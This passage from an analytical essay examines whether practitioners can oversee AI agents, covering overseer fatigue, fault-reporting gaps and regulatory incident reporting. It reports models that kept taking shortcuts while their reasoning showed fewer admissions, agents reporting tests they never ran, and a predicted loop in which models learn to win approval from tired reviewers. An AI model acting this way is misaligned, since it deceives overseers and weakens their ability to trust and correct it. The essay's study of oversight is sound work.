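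A programmer who had learned to search the reasoning for such admissions would have found fewer of them and might have concluded that the model had improved. This is a harder problem than an ordinary update, because the behaviour continued while the clue to it became less reliable. Google, which had access to the training run, found the cause. Practitioners could have discovered that a particular result was bad, but they could not have learned from everyday use why the admissions had become rarer.

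Practitioners can check an agent's actions instead of its explanations. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing the agent's summary of its work with the raw log of what it did, which catches an agent that reports a test it never ran. This takes time, though, and even a log that shows every step of a shortcut may not make it obvious that the agent took one.

### Whether overseeing wears out the overseer

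Mitchell and colleagues object more generally to relying on practitioners, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". As an agent takes over more of a task, its overseers have fewer occasions to weigh evidence and learn to understand the work. They lose track of what is happening and begin to approve requests quickly. If developers then treat those approvals as a sign of success and train on them, new models will produce confident, easy-to-skim summaries that win approval from tired people, which makes the next round of oversight worse.

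*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new measurements, and some steps in its argument have stronger evidence than others. The drop in attention is the best supported, since paid testers of Anthropic's coding agent refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Evidence of lasting skill loss is weaker, since experienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial showed no clear decline after using AI. The training loop is a prediction.

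A milder version of the loop can occur even when reviewers are not tired. Suppose that a model has 100 faults and users can see 50 of them. They report all 50, and the developer fixes 45. The new model has 55 faults, of which users can see only 5. The model is much better, but its users now catch 9% of its faults instead of 50%, although they are as skilled as before. Developers who learn mainly from complaints will tend to leave unreported faults unfixed. If the users had missed different faults from one another, together they would have reported more of them.

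Mitchell and colleagues give two arguments against the view that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas a person overseeing an agent authorises actions while the agent carries out a plan. The second is that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first argument describes the task convincingly. Researchers could measure whether people adapt by testing the same overseers with seeded errors over a year or two.

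Mitchell and colleagues prefer regular unaided practice to bans. They would also have overseers rotate between tasks and take enforced breaks, and they would remove output targets that penalize careful checking. They want the person who approves the output not to benefit from its approval. A clerk who is behind on summaries, for example, has a reason to accept the next one.

### Misfits that only an insider can see

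Defenders of distributed oversight can reply that practitioners notice when AI output doesn't fit their own work, which central tests can't detect. A developer can test whether a summary is accurate, but not whether it leaves out a minor witness who matters to one judge because of another case on the same docket.

Such misfits are probably common. When Potts and Sudhof tried newer models, plausible answers to a question the user had not asked were still among the most frequent failures. These answers were especially associated with creative writing, where often only the user knows the goal.

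But users did not object in these cases. The cases show that AI often misses what people want, but not whether people notice. Failures that users did point out were most closely associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof attribute this to expert users who can spot mistakes and are willing to complain. That fits the reply better, although code is also unusually easy to check.

The experiment with 113 people counts against the reply, since the participants approved most of the overstepping themselves. But it is a poor test of local knowledge because they were supervising a simulated day rather than their own work. A better test would collect the misfits that practitioners report over several months, ask the developer which ones its own tests had already found, and have independent experts search a sample of the same output for any the practitioners missed.

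The evidence reasonably supports the reply's claim that central tests miss failures that depend on local standards, but there is much less support for its claim that practitioners catch them. The fifth premise is therefore strongest for these failures and weakest for those that a developer or an automated check can find. For example, Anthropic's automated check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did.

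The best reason to rely on practitioners is their knowledge of local standards. Clerks gain this knowledge with or without AI, which complicates the argument against early restriction. However, a ban may have deprived them of the habit of checking a fluent summary against that knowledge.

Even when someone catches an AI failure, the developer may never hear about it. When the high-risk rules apply, Article 26 will require organisations to tell the supplier immediately about a serious incident, and to report and stop using a system they have reason to think presents a risk. But a summary that leaves out one witness will rarely be serious enough to require a report.
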